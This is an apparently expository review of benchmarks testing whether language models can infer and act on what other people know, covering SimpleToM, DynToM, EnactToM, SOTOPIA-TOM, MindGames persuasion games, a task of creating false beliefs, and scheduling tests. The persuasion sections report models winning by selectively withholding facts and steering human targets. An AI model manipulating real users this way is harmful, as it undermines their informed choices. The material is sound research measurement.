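GPT-5 almost always correctly identified what the person was unaware of, but it got about a third of the behaviour questions and more than half of the judgements wrong. Reasoning helped o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 a lot, but it helped o1, a later model than o1-preview, much less. Raising o1's reasoning effort added only about one percentage point.

Performance also varied by subject, and models predicted behaviour best in stories about health products. In one, a sports therapist praises a cream to an athlete without mentioning that it contains a banned substance. In such cases, models tended to predict correctly that the athlete would buy the cream, but then judged the purchase unreasonable. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models more alert to health topics.

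Later scores do not separate naming a belief from using it, and none are for the strongest models of late 2026. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, list a score of 77% for GPT-5.4 on what appears to be SimpleToM, which would be some improvement on GPT-5's average of 68%. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, tested models on 891 SimpleToM questions and report 67.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 49.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% on the same questions, but the same version averaged 24.4% in Gu and colleagues' test, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

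### Reminders and step-by-step reasoning

Gu and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the prompt. In the reminder condition, the prompt contained the question about awareness and the model's own answer to it, followed by the question about behaviour or judgement. The table shows how two of the models responded:

| Prompt | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
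|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49.5% | 15.3% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8% | 39.2% | 77.2% | 39.4% |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8% | 42.2% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| Think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 77.8% |
| Reminder and awareness instruction together | 93.5% | 94.7% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did not reliably lead the models to consider what the person knew. In the snake story, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour's main concern would be safety and again chose animal control. When the prompt mentioned awareness, GPT-4o noted that the neighbour did not know about the snake and answered correctly.

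The reminder worked much better for behaviour than for judgement in most models. With the reminder, Llama-3.1-405B reached 89.5% on behaviour but only 25.8% on judgement. A general instruction in the system prompt to consider everyone's mental state changed little.

### Missing capacity or unused competence?

Saxena and colleagues, in their October 2026 study, measure the gap as

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

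On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B named mental states correctly 99.4% of the time. It scored 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement, an average of about 27.5%, which leaves a gap of 71.9 points. Its overall score of 51.5% doesn't show that it was nearly perfect at one task and worse than guessing at the other two. A small gap is not necessarily good, because a model that does badly on both kinds of question also has one.

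The researchers consider two explanations. The missing-capacity hypothesis is that the model lacks some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a prediction, which would mean the model itself needs improving. The unused-competence hypothesis is that the model has the relevant social knowledge but doesn't consistently apply it when it answers an ordinary prompt. If so, better prompting might be enough.

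Saxena and colleagues compared several kinds of help, including the reminder, a worked example in the prompt (a question with its correct answer), and brief training during the test. For each question, they trained a small set of added weights for three steps on an answered example, let the model answer, and then reset the weights.

| Model and help | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
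| Llama-3.1-8B, no help | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| with a reminder | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| with a worked example | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B, no help | 100% | 69.6% | 3.1% |
| with a reminder | 100% | 74.8% | 17.6% |
| with a worked example | 100% | 73.4% | 26.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no help | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% |
| with a reminder | 83.6% | 62.0% | 85.4% |
| with a worked example | 81.2% | 60.5% | 45.4% |

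The worked example was always a behaviour question with its answer, which may be why it improved predictions of behaviour in all three models. But it worsened Llama's and Qwen's judgements, so better predictions do not guarantee better judgements. Adding the brief training to the reminder raised overall scores by a further 1.3 to 5.5 points.

The gap was much smaller on other benchmarks, and on one it was reversed. DynToM has 78,100 questions about how characters' mental states change in 1,100 social situations, each of which follows two characters through five scenes. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that language models score 44.7% below people on DynToM on average. In one example, Henry, a hotel employee, suspects some guests, learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, and later catches a colleague falsifying inventory records. An explicit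 question is about what Henry believes in the first scene, while an applied one is about how his belief changes over all five.

Qwen got 30.5% of the explicit questions and 37.8% of the applied ones right, a gap of −7.3 points. This could mean it can follow a change in belief without being able to name each state. But a question about how Henry's belief changes is still about his belief, not about what he will do. Saxena and colleagues' labels therefore cover rather different skills on different benchmarks.

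DynToM also provides the best evidence that some models lack the capacity to use mental states, even ones they don't have to infer. It gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene. Even then, Qwen answered 42.2% of the questions correctly and Llama 22.0%. GPT-oss answered 14.5% correctly, about the same as guessing.

### What does a reminder prove?

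A reminder gives the model the belief, but it also indicates that awareness matters for the next question. Chung and colleagues tried to separate these effects in Jev, a commercial model that chooses from listed options and gives each a probability instead of writing text. Most of its improvement came from being shown the related question. The effect of adding a predicted mental state varied by task. A reminder may therefore work partly like the location hint in Thinking for Doing, by indicating what to reason about.

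With a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 96.9% of behaviours correctly, so it is hard to argue that it lacked the ability. The reminder took Llama-3.1-8B from being consistently wrong to 63.2% correct, which is weaker evidence because guessing gives 50%.

Saxena and colleagues are cautious about both hypotheses. If help succeeds, the model can do better than it does with an ordinary prompt, but the help may have supplied something the model lacked. If help fails, a different kind might still work. This caution is justified, but it makes both hypotheses hard to refute with experiments of this kind. It would be more informative to change the belief, for example by telling the model that Emily's neighbour *has* heard about the snake, and see whether its prediction changes to match.

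If a model needs a reminder to use an ability, that ability is also of limited use to people who don't know to give one. Priya happened to ask whether Tom knew about the new time before she asked for the message, but many users would ask for the message first.

### Are the applied questions harder, or just ambiguous?

Applied questions need more steps. Judging the neighbour requires working out what the neighbour knows, what a person with that knowledge would do, and whether anyone could blame them for it. Each extra step is another chance for error, so accuracy should drop somewhat even in a model that uses beliefs well. But difficulty alone should push scores on a two-option question towards 50%. Llama-3.1-405B scored 10% on judgement, which means it usually chose the answer that would be right if the person knew the hidden fact.

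The model may have interpreted the question differently. "Was that reasonable?" can mean "Was it sensible given what she knew?" or "Was it a good idea given the facts?", and under the second meaning, buying mouldy crisps is not reasonable. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings, such as whether the person was wrong to act as they did, and three large models still scored no more than 30%. However, these wordings all mention the action the person did not take, such as reporting the mould, which may draw attention to the hidden fact. The crowdworkers who checked the stories approved the facts and the actions but were not asked about the judgements.

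Some answers in the key are also debatable. In one story, William has an infected spider bite under his clothes, and a coworker invites him to play beach volleyball, expecting him to accept enthusiastically. The key counts this expectation as reasonable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the opposite answer, on the defensible grounds that the coworker should have allowed for William declining, whether or not the coworker knew about the bite.

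Ambiguity can't explain everything, though. Gu and colleagues asked people 150 of the questions, and people's accuracy fell much less from one type of question to the next than GPT-5's did. GPT-5 also got about a third of the behaviour questions wrong, even though they are clearer than the judgement questions.

A more serious weakness is that nobody in SimpleToM ever knows the hidden fact, so the right answers are always that the person is unaware, will act accordingly and is being reasonable. A model that always answers "unaware" gets full marks on the explicit questions without understanding the stories, and one that always answers "not reasonable" gets zero on the judgements. GPT-oss comes close to this pattern, with 100% on the explicit questions and 3.1% on the judgements. Gu and colleagues kept to false beliefs, as the Sally-Anne task does. Stories in which Mary has opened the can and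 seen the mould would still be useful as controls, because they would show whether a model gives the same answer every time.

The scoring method also matters. Gu and colleagues had models reply with the letter of an option, while Saxena and colleagues calculated which option the model assigned a higher probability. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.4% on judgement by the first method and 74.0% by the second. The gap formula gives Qwen gaps of 52 and 21 points on the two sets of results, and Llama-3.1-8B gaps of 42 and 72, so the model with the larger gap differs between the studies. Both studies find a gap in both models, but its exact size means little.

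### Do the findings apply to larger models?

Saxena and colleagues tested only three open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the gap persists in the largest models. GPT-5's scores show that the gap was still there in 2025. The larger models of 2024 gained more from a reminder than Llama-3.1-8B did, and with the awareness instruction added, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B all averaged at least 94% over the three types of question. This makes unused competence the more plausible explanation for large models, at least in two-sentence stories, while both explanations remain possible for small ones.

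Yang and colleagues tested newer models on less formulaic stories, adapting 500 short passages from human-written fiction so that each contains a fact the character cannot know. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who finds an injured person in the bushes, out of Mark's sight. Rufus does not come back. The question is whether Mark will look for the dog or call an ambulance. People with no training on the task chose correctly 92% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, scored 23 points lower, and GPT-5.4 scored 61%.

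## Can agents act on what their partners know?

In the tests described so far, the model answers questions about a text or plays a simple game against a partner with fixed habits. Other tests put the model among agents who know different things, so it has to decide whom to tell, whom to ask and what to keep to itself. Models often do badly when each agent has private facts and can send only a few messages. But GPT-5 beat people at a task in which one player controls what everyone else sees.

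### Household tasks with private facts

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of agents, usually three, in a simulated 3D house and gives them tasks such as placing a picture frame on the right cabinet. In all 300 tasks, some rooms are closed to some agents, and messages are limited. In 57% of the tasks, agents can message only certain teammates, so a fact may have to pass through a third agent. Each agent has its own secrets, such as which cabinet is the right one, but these never include advice on whom to tell. Half the tasks are purely cooperative, and in the other half agents also have private aims.

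The goal of each task is a formula with two kinds of condition. Physical conditions describe the house, for example that the bowl is on the table. Knowledge conditions use an operator, K:

K_A(p) = agent A knows p, because it has seen p for itself or a teammate has told it

The operator can be nested. If p is "the bowl is on the table", then K_A(K_B(p)) means that A knows that B knows the bowl is on the table. Juneja and colleagues call the number of nested Ks the depth, and their tasks have depths from one to three.

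Task completion depends only on the physical conditions. The knowledge conditions become belief probes, questions that each agent answers after the episode, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. Each task gives a functional score for the state of the house and a literal score for the answers.

A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs, writes the tasks. It starts with the formula and then writes the secrets and the description that all agents see. Each task has to pass several checks:

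1. A program checks that the objects exist and that the formula has the requested depth.
2. A planner searches for a series of moves that achieves the goal. It treats seeing and telling as moves, and each act of telling uses up a message. For K_A(K_B(p)), B could put the bowl on the table, see it there and spend a message telling A that it knows.
3. Two language models rate the task on eight criteria, including whether every agent is needed and whether the secrets give away how to coordinate.
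4. Agents attempt the task with all secrets revealed to everyone. If they still fail, the problem is probably in moving around or handling objects, and the task is rejected.

The last check matters most for a test of theory of mind. Without it, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information. But the checks do not measure how hard a task is for agents who each have only part of the information. The planner is given all the secrets, so it can find a plan that no agent in the house could work out. There are also no human scores for comparison.

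### A picture frame on the wrong cabinet

One cooperative task involves three agents, here called A, B and C. A picture frame is on a stool in the closet and belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen.

- A knows that cabinet 43 is the right one but cannot enter the kitchen.
- B knows where the frame is but cannot enter the closet.
- C can enter both rooms but knows neither fact.

A should immediately tell a teammate about cabinet 43, but it spends the first four turns looking for objects and sends no message. On turn 5, B guesses that the frame belongs on cabinet 40 and asks C to fetch it and put it there. C does so on turn 10 and reports back, and B uses its last message to declare that everything is done. A asks C to move the frame to cabinet 43 on turn 16, when the episode is about to end.

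Juneja and colleagues blame A for not foreseeing that B would guess. A made much the same mistake as Priya's assistant when it wrote to Tom. But B also contributed by passing on a guess as fact. If B had told C that it didn't know which cabinet was right, C might have waited or asked.

### How large is the gap on these tasks?

Juneja and colleagues divided the benchmark into a standard and a hard split and ran each task three times. On the hard split, no model completed any task in all three runs. In their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, they compare this 0% with an average of 45.0% on the belief probes.

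The 45.0% is an average over single runs, while the 0% counts only tasks where the model succeeded in all three runs. A model that succeeds in 6.7% of runs, as Gemini-Pro did, would succeed three times in a row on about 0.03% of tasks if all tasks were equally hard, so a score of zero is unsurprising. If the probes must also be right in all three runs, their average falls from 45.0% to 16.4%.

The table compares single runs:

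| Model | Standard, tasks | Standard, probes | Hard, tasks | Hard, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
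| *Average* | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

*\*Some runs are missing and count as failures.*

On the hard split, every model did much better on the probes than on the tasks. On the standard split, the average probe and task scores were almost the same, and both Gemini models did better on the tasks. The gap therefore depends on which split is used.

Task selection explains part of the gap between task scores and probe scores. The coding agent that wrote new tasks was shown examples of earlier ones, and current models had failed 80% of those examples for the standard split and 90% for the hard split. A new task was also accepted only if the screening model failed it with partial information and completed it with all secrets revealed. This process lowers task scores, but nothing in it selected for difficult probes. The probes on the hard split were actually easier, with an average score more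 than twice as high as on the standard split. A gap that comes from harder tasks and easier probes is weak evidence that models fail to use beliefs they have.

A right answer to a probe doesn't show that the agent had the belief when it needed it, either. The probes come after the last turn and cover facts in the goal formula. In the picture-frame task, A needed to realise by turn 5 that B did not know which cabinet was the right one. A could easily have worked this out by the end, after B had sent the frame to the wrong cabinet.

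Each split has 150 tasks, but the reported percentages and error margins match only 40 per split, of which 22 are cooperative and 18 are mixed. For example, Gemini-Pro completed 77.3% of the standard cooperative tasks at least once, which is 17 out of 22. With so few tasks, a difference of a few percentage points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

### What went wrong in forty failures

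Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed episodes and attributed 37 of them to poor handling of who knew what. In seven, an agent withheld a crucial fact until a teammate had acted on a wrong guess, as A did. In eight, an agent did something without making sure that the teammate who needed to know found out. In four, agents wasted scarce messages. The rest involved private aims or requests that a teammate could not carry out, such as asking an agent to put down a bowl in a room it couldn't enter.

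Some of these explanations are more convincing than others. In one failed episode, an agent opened the fridge, as the goal required, and then told its teammates about a bowl and a plate but not about the fridge. Juneja and colleagues count this as a breakdown in the chain of knowledge. However, success depends only on physical conditions, and the fridge was open. The agent also told its teammates that they still had to find a bottle, which is a more likely reason for the failure.

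In another episode, the team's goal was to have the fridge open, but one agent had a private aim to have it closed. The agent announced that it would close the fridge and then did. The benchmark's private aims are not supposed to conflict directly with the shared goal, but this one did. Announcing the plan may have been poor strategy, but the agent was following its instructions when it closed the fridge.

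A separate experiment gives better evidence that coordination is part of the difficulty. The researchers allowed secrets to include advice, such as whom to ask and whom to tell next, so the agents no longer had to work out for themselves who needed which fact. The average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

### Sharing some facts and protecting others

In a household task, an agent with unlimited messages could tell everyone everything, but doing that in an office might reveal a colleague's medical history. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can share what others need and keep the rest private. It extends SOTOPIA, an earlier simulation of conversations between two agents, to groups of three to five, who can post to everyone or send private messages. Its 160 scenarios come from eight fields, including healthcare, finance and law.

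In one scenario, a manager, an HR officer and a finance officer are planning layoffs. The manager needs to find the earliest date the rules allow. The HR officer knows which employee is on protected leave and must not reveal it. In a failed run, the manager asks the finance officer about layoff policy, which is HR's responsibility, and the HR officer names the employee in the public channel.

A language model, GPT-5.2, reads each conversation and scores it on four measures:

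- **Disclosure:** did agents give the facts they were allowed to share to the right people, through the right channel?
- **Inquiry:** did they ask the right person for the facts they lacked?
- **Efficiency:** how early did they get those facts?
- **Privacy violations:** how often did they reveal something they should have protected?

A geometric mean combines the four measures into one score between 0 and 1, so a very poor result on any one of them pulls the score down. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 30 conversations and found 94.7% of its decisions correct.

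YS and colleagues tested six models with a plain prompt and three more elaborate ones. A privacy checklist has the model review its goals, the channel and possible leaks before each message. The other two have it consider the other agents. With the "coach" prompt, a second call to the same model analyses what each of the others knows and wants, starting afresh every turn. With the "belief" prompt, the model keeps a record of this and updates it as messages arrive.

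A control run on GPT-4o keeps a record of the same size, updated just as often, but the model uses it to plan its own next steps instead of describing the other agents. This shows how much of the improvement comes from keeping organised notes of any kind.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, combined score | GPT-4o, violations | GPT-5, combined score | GPT-5, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.153 | 9.2% | 0.526 | 8.1% |
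| Privacy checklist | 0.275 | 8.8% | 0.592 | 3.8% |
| Coach | 0.319 | 1.9% | 0.621 | 5.5% |
| Belief record | 0.402 | 2.7% | 0.605 | 7.6% |
| Record of its own plans | 0.329 | 7.1% | – | – |

The coach and belief prompts raised the combined score of all six models. For GPT-4o, a record of its own plans produced about 70% of the gain that the belief record did, so most of that gain probably came from keeping notes. Describing the other agents added the rest. It also clearly reduced privacy violations, which fell to 2.7% with the belief record and 7.1% with the plan record. GPT-5 gained much less, and the simple checklist protected its secrets best.

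Inquiry was the weakest measure for every model, with scores between 0.13 and 0.32 across the four main prompts. In 80% of the failed cases, the agent never asked for the missing fact. YS and colleagues see this as a basic weakness. Each agent has a list of what it may share but has to work out for itself what to ask. But the measure counts only deliberate questions, so an agent gets no credit when a colleague volunteers a fact, even if there is nothing left to ask. This may matter a lot for GPT-5, which scored at most 0.29 on inquiry but at least 0.93 on efficiency, so it generally got the facts it needed early.

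The list of what to share also makes disclosure a weaker test of theory of mind, because an agent can do well by following the list without considering what its colleagues already know.

### Persuading someone whose beliefs are hidden

To change someone's mind, you may first need to find out what they believe. Psychologists use the term *planning theory of mind* for the ability to plan actions that change another person's mental states. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a persuasion game designed to test this ability.

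A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example about AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and wants proposal A. The target doesn't know four of them and initially prefers C. If the target likes both safety and speed, the persuader can win by revealing that A increases speed and that C reduces safety. But it must withhold the benefits of B, or the target will choose B instead.

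The target is a program that always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences, given what it knows. It truthfully answers questions about its knowledge and preferences but offers no information unprompted. The persuader can see the target's knowledge and preferences in the *revealed* condition but has to ask about them in the *hidden* condition. A persuader who reveals six facts at random succeeds about 7.5% of the time.

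The 124 human participants won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model, won 78% of the revealed games but only about 10% to 20% of the hidden ones (figures in different parts of the paper disagree). It revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the target knew and liked in about 40% of games, while none of the models did so in more than 23%.

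Moore and colleagues then varied the hidden game, with 20 games per version. o1-preview won 60% of games when it was shown an example of a well-played game beforehand. It won 80% when it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking and revealing, about as many as when it could see the target's beliefs. Like the reminders in SimpleToM, these changes suggest that the model could use information about another mind but often did not seek it. By contrast, GPT-4o and two Llama models asked more questions in these versions but did not win more often.

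Winning a revealed game requires withholding just as much information, and o1-preview did that well. So models probably don't lose because they are trained to be helpful and therefore tell the target everything.

### Persuading people instead of a program

In a follow-up, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, against the same program and then against people. In one experiment, the human targets played a role with assigned preferences. In another, they acted on their own opinions. The table shows how often the persuader won:

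| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own opinions | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own opinions | o3 | 43% | 94% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program when it had to find out the target's beliefs, but it did at least as well as human persuaders when the targets were people. Its lead in the hidden games was not statistically significant, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. The researchers also excluded many games, more than half in the last experiment, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the target's own preferences.

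People seem to have been easier to persuade because they were more cooperative. They volunteered what they wanted to know, so o3 rarely needed to ask. When two proposals were equally good, people could choose the one the persuader wanted, while the program kept its original choice. In the role-playing games, people almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice would have been, so they weren't simply making mistakes.

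Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen if it had received the same information as the role-playing targets. In the hidden games, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. So human persuaders also won without the careful selection of facts that the program requires. Persuading people successfully is therefore poor evidence that a person or a model has planning theory of mind.

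The researchers suggest that o3 has learned associations between what people say and do, but lacks a model of how mental states cause behaviour. They acknowledge that it may also have failed against the program because it struggled to plan over several turns or because the program's replies were unhelpful. The earlier result with o1-preview supports this caution. That model won 80% of games when it had to choose between asking and revealing, which would be unlikely if it had no grasp of how beliefs lead to choices.

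### Creating a belief without saying anything

People can also change someone's beliefs by controlling what that person sees. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne task so that the player has to create the false belief. Its test builds on the rules of ExploreToM, the story generator described earlier.

One goal is that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, although it is in the reception and she is in the cafeteria. The player can achieve this in three steps:

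1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception while she is away.

Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve beliefs about beliefs. Of the 600 tasks, 440 require at least one false belief. For comparison, 40 online participants each attempted 15 tasks after passing two simple practice tasks. They moved people and objects with a mouse, while the models worked in text.

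Slater and colleagues also made a question-and-answer version of each task. It tells a story in which the same goal comes about and asks where everything is and what the characters believe. To pass, a model has to answer every question correctly. These are the results for the 440 false-belief tasks:

| Player | Acting | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 54.8% | – |
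| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 0.2% | 10.0% |

This compares stating and using beliefs more fairly than EnactToM does, because both versions of each task have the same goal and the tasks weren't chosen for being hard to act on. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions, but it completed only a third of the tasks when it had to act. GPT-5 was worse at answering questions than three models that it easily beat at acting.

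GPT-5 showed no significant gap between answering questions and acting. It completed 74 tasks whose questions it had failed, and it answered the questions correctly for 62 tasks it failed to complete. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks that require acting. Acting may also be easier in one respect, because the player can choose a simple plan, while answering the questions requires following whatever happens in the story.

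Results are very different on tasks that involve only true beliefs. GPT-5 completed about 88% of them and people 89%. Claude 3 Haiku did about as well, though it completed just one of the 440 false-belief tasks. As in the chocolate example, true beliefs are a weak test, because a player can often create them by gathering everyone in one room and letting them watch.

People with more practice might score higher than the human participants, who had one attempt at each task and little reason to try hard. Even so, the participants' results varied less between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than those of the stronger models.

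GPT-5's success here does not contradict the poor results in EnactToM, which tested other models on a different problem. Slater and colleagues' player sees the whole scene and can send any character anywhere, and the characters always obey. The player knows what each character has seen because it decided where they went. The agents in EnactToM's house had to work out what their teammates knew from a few messages, while the teammates were making their own plans.

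## Where between evidence, belief and action is performance lost?

An assistant that deals with other people has to get from what it observes to a good result, and it can go wrong anywhere on the way. For Priya's assistant, the steps are:

1. Evidence: Tom has not opened the message that announces the new time.
2. Belief: Tom still thinks the meeting is at three.
3. Action: include the new time in the message about his slides.
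4. Result: Tom arrives at one.

If Tom arrives at three, that alone doesn't show which step failed. The assistant may have overlooked the unread message, or it may have known what Tom thought but left out the new time. It may also have sent him the new time in a message he never read.

Researchers can separate the steps by supplying the correct output of one and measuring the next. In a supplied-belief condition, they would tell the assistant that Tom expects a three o'clock start and then ask for the message. If the message now includes the new time, the problem came before the action. If it doesn't, the assistant is failing to use the belief. As a rough calculation:

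loss up to the belief = score with true beliefs supplied − score without help

loss after the belief = perfect score − score with true beliefs supplied

These are only estimates, because supplying the belief also draws the model's attention to what Tom knows, as the reminders in SimpleToM do. Riemer and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA-3 instead supplied the partner's next move, which leaves the model even less to work out.

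### Household tasks and calendars

In October 2026, Yin and colleagues adapted two existing tests so that the people in them know different things. In one of them, C-WAH, people in a simulated house move objects and send each other messages. The model reads everything that has happened, then answers separate questions about where objects are, what each person has seen or heard, what each person believes, and where a given person would go to fetch an object. Each question comes in a new prompt, so a mistake in one answer cannot affect the next. The model also coordinates the people, making at most 20 decisions to assign jobs, send messages or have someone explore.

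Yin and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 with reasoning switched off and three commercial models with medium reasoning. The task-completion percentages are based on 40 tasks.

| Model | Beliefs | Beliefs, told who learned what | Where would they go? | Where would they go, beliefs supplied | Tasks completed | Tasks completed, beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% | 60.2% | 66.5% | 100% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
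| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 91.4% | 82.1% | 100% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 92.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 100% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 99.6% | 83.9% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

Several models already lost a lot of performance between evidence and belief. Qwen3.5-4B got 93% of the facts about the house right but only 34% of the answers about what each person had learned. When told who had learned what, Qwen3.5-27B and Claude both got over 90% of the beliefs right, so their main difficulty had been tracking what each person learned. Even with this information, the two smaller Qwen models got at least 30% of the beliefs wrong.

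False beliefs were harder than true ones. Claude gave 91% of people's up-to-date beliefs correctly, but only 64% of their outdated ones. When a person didn't know where an object was, Claude identified this 48% of the time. It tended to report changes in belief that hadn't happened, with errors on 36% of the beliefs that should have stayed the same and 8% of those that should have changed. GPT-6.1 Sol was more likely to miss real changes, with errors on 4% of the beliefs that should have stayed the same and 16% of those that should have changed.

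In the table, every model scored at least 99% when it was given the correct beliefs. This is weak evidence that the step from belief to decision is easy, because the question was where the person thought the object was, and the prompt already contained the answer. Without this help, Gemini chose the wrong place in 30 of 218 cases, and in 26 of these its separate answers about everyone's beliefs were all correct. In those 26 cases it could state the beliefs but did not use them. Gu and colleagues found the same gap in short stories, with older models and a shorter task.

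Qwen3.5-4B had the opposite pattern. It made 145 correct decisions, but got at least one belief wrong in every one of those cases. This can happen because the decision depends on only one of the many beliefs tested.

Completing a task takes more than one such decision. When given the correct beliefs, Qwen3.5-9B scored 99.1% on individual decisions but completed only one of 40 tasks. In 35 of the 40, it never gave anyone a job and kept sending people to explore. Qwen3.5-27B benefited most from the correct beliefs, going from 22 completed tasks to 30. The commercial models completed at least 37 with or without them, including Claude, which had answered more than a quarter of the belief questions incorrectly.

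Three simple scripts help explain how a model can succeed without knowing everyone's beliefs. Of the 43 tasks, a script that worked from people's beliefs completed 42, while one that started from the true locations of objects completed 13. A script that started by exploring completed 39 without inferring any beliefs.

Actions also produce new evidence, since people see things as they move around. In 35 tasks, models received a route for carrying an object and then had to state what everyone believed afterwards. All the deliveries succeeded, but no Qwen model got a full set of beliefs right. Claude's accuracy was 93.7% after routes it had chosen itself and 68.8% after routes it had been given.

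### Knowing the calendars and failing to plan

In the other test, CalBench, five people must fit five meetings into sixteen time slots. Each slot in a person's calendar is free, blocked, or holds an appointment that the person can move for a penalty. Two people learn that one of their movable appointments is in fact fixed, and they tell either the whole group or just one colleague. For each person, the model must find the workable schedule with the lowest penalty, given what that person knows.

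Yin and colleagues explain this with a smaller example. A, B and C want the earliest hour when all three are free, and at first they think two, three and four o'clock would all work. B then learns he is busy at two and tells only A. C learns she is busy at three and also tells only A. Given what each of them knows, A should propose four o'clock, B three and C two. All three answers are correct, even though only A's time would actually work.

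On 91 stories with five people each, Claude Opus 5.5 got all 455 people's beliefs right, but only 309 of its schedules (67.9%) were the cheapest. Qwen3.5-27B got beliefs right for fewer people (440) but found the cheapest schedule more often (400 times). Qwen3.5-9B found the cheapest schedule 227 times, although it got all of a person's beliefs right for only 66 people. So a model could be much better at stating beliefs than at planning, or much worse.

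Supplying the beliefs helped some models. On 335 schedules, Claude's correct answers rose from 232 to 259 when it received the beliefs in words and to 283 when it received them in symbols. Qwen3.5-4B improved from 44 to 141 with symbols, while Qwen3.5-9B stayed at about 180. With beliefs in words, more of the 9B model's schedules were workable (237 instead of 192). They met more of the constraints but more often missed the cheapest solution.

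These results are weaker evidence about using beliefs than they seem. The researchers calculated that a planner that ignored what each person knew, and gave everyone the best schedule for the true calendars, would be correct in 466 of 485 cases, or 96%. Most of Claude's failures must therefore be planning failures, which it would also have made if everyone had known everything. Only the other 19 cases require a different schedule for someone who is missing information. Gemini got all 19 right, Qwen3.5-27B got 13, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each, and the two small models got none. Those 19 cases come from only six scheduling tasks, so the ranking could easily change with more tasks.

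Every model ran each task only once, so a difference of one task in 40, such as Claude's drop from 38 to 37 when it received the beliefs, is too small to interpret. Even Qwen3.5-27B's gain of eight tasks would be worth checking with repeated runs.

### Requests based on a mistake

When a user asks an assistant for help, the assistant often needs to consider the user's own belief, which may be wrong. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees an error message saying that a module cannot be found. He assumes that the package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is there, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it won't help. A good assistant would work out why he is asking and switch the environment.

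The benchmark has 390 tasks of this kind, covering software, education, cultural knowledge and personal preferences. A language model wrote the mistaken beliefs and requests, starting from existing datasets. In the separate condition, the tested model answers three questions in independent prompts: what the user believes, what kind of person the user is, and how to help. In the guided condition, it gets one prompt with instructions to infer the user's beliefs and background and then use them in its solution. Both conditions provide the same facts. Another condition adds ten turns of earlier conversation to the guided prompt.

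A judge model scores each solution from 0 to 100. These are averages over the four subject areas:

| Model | Separate | Guided | Guided, with ten turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
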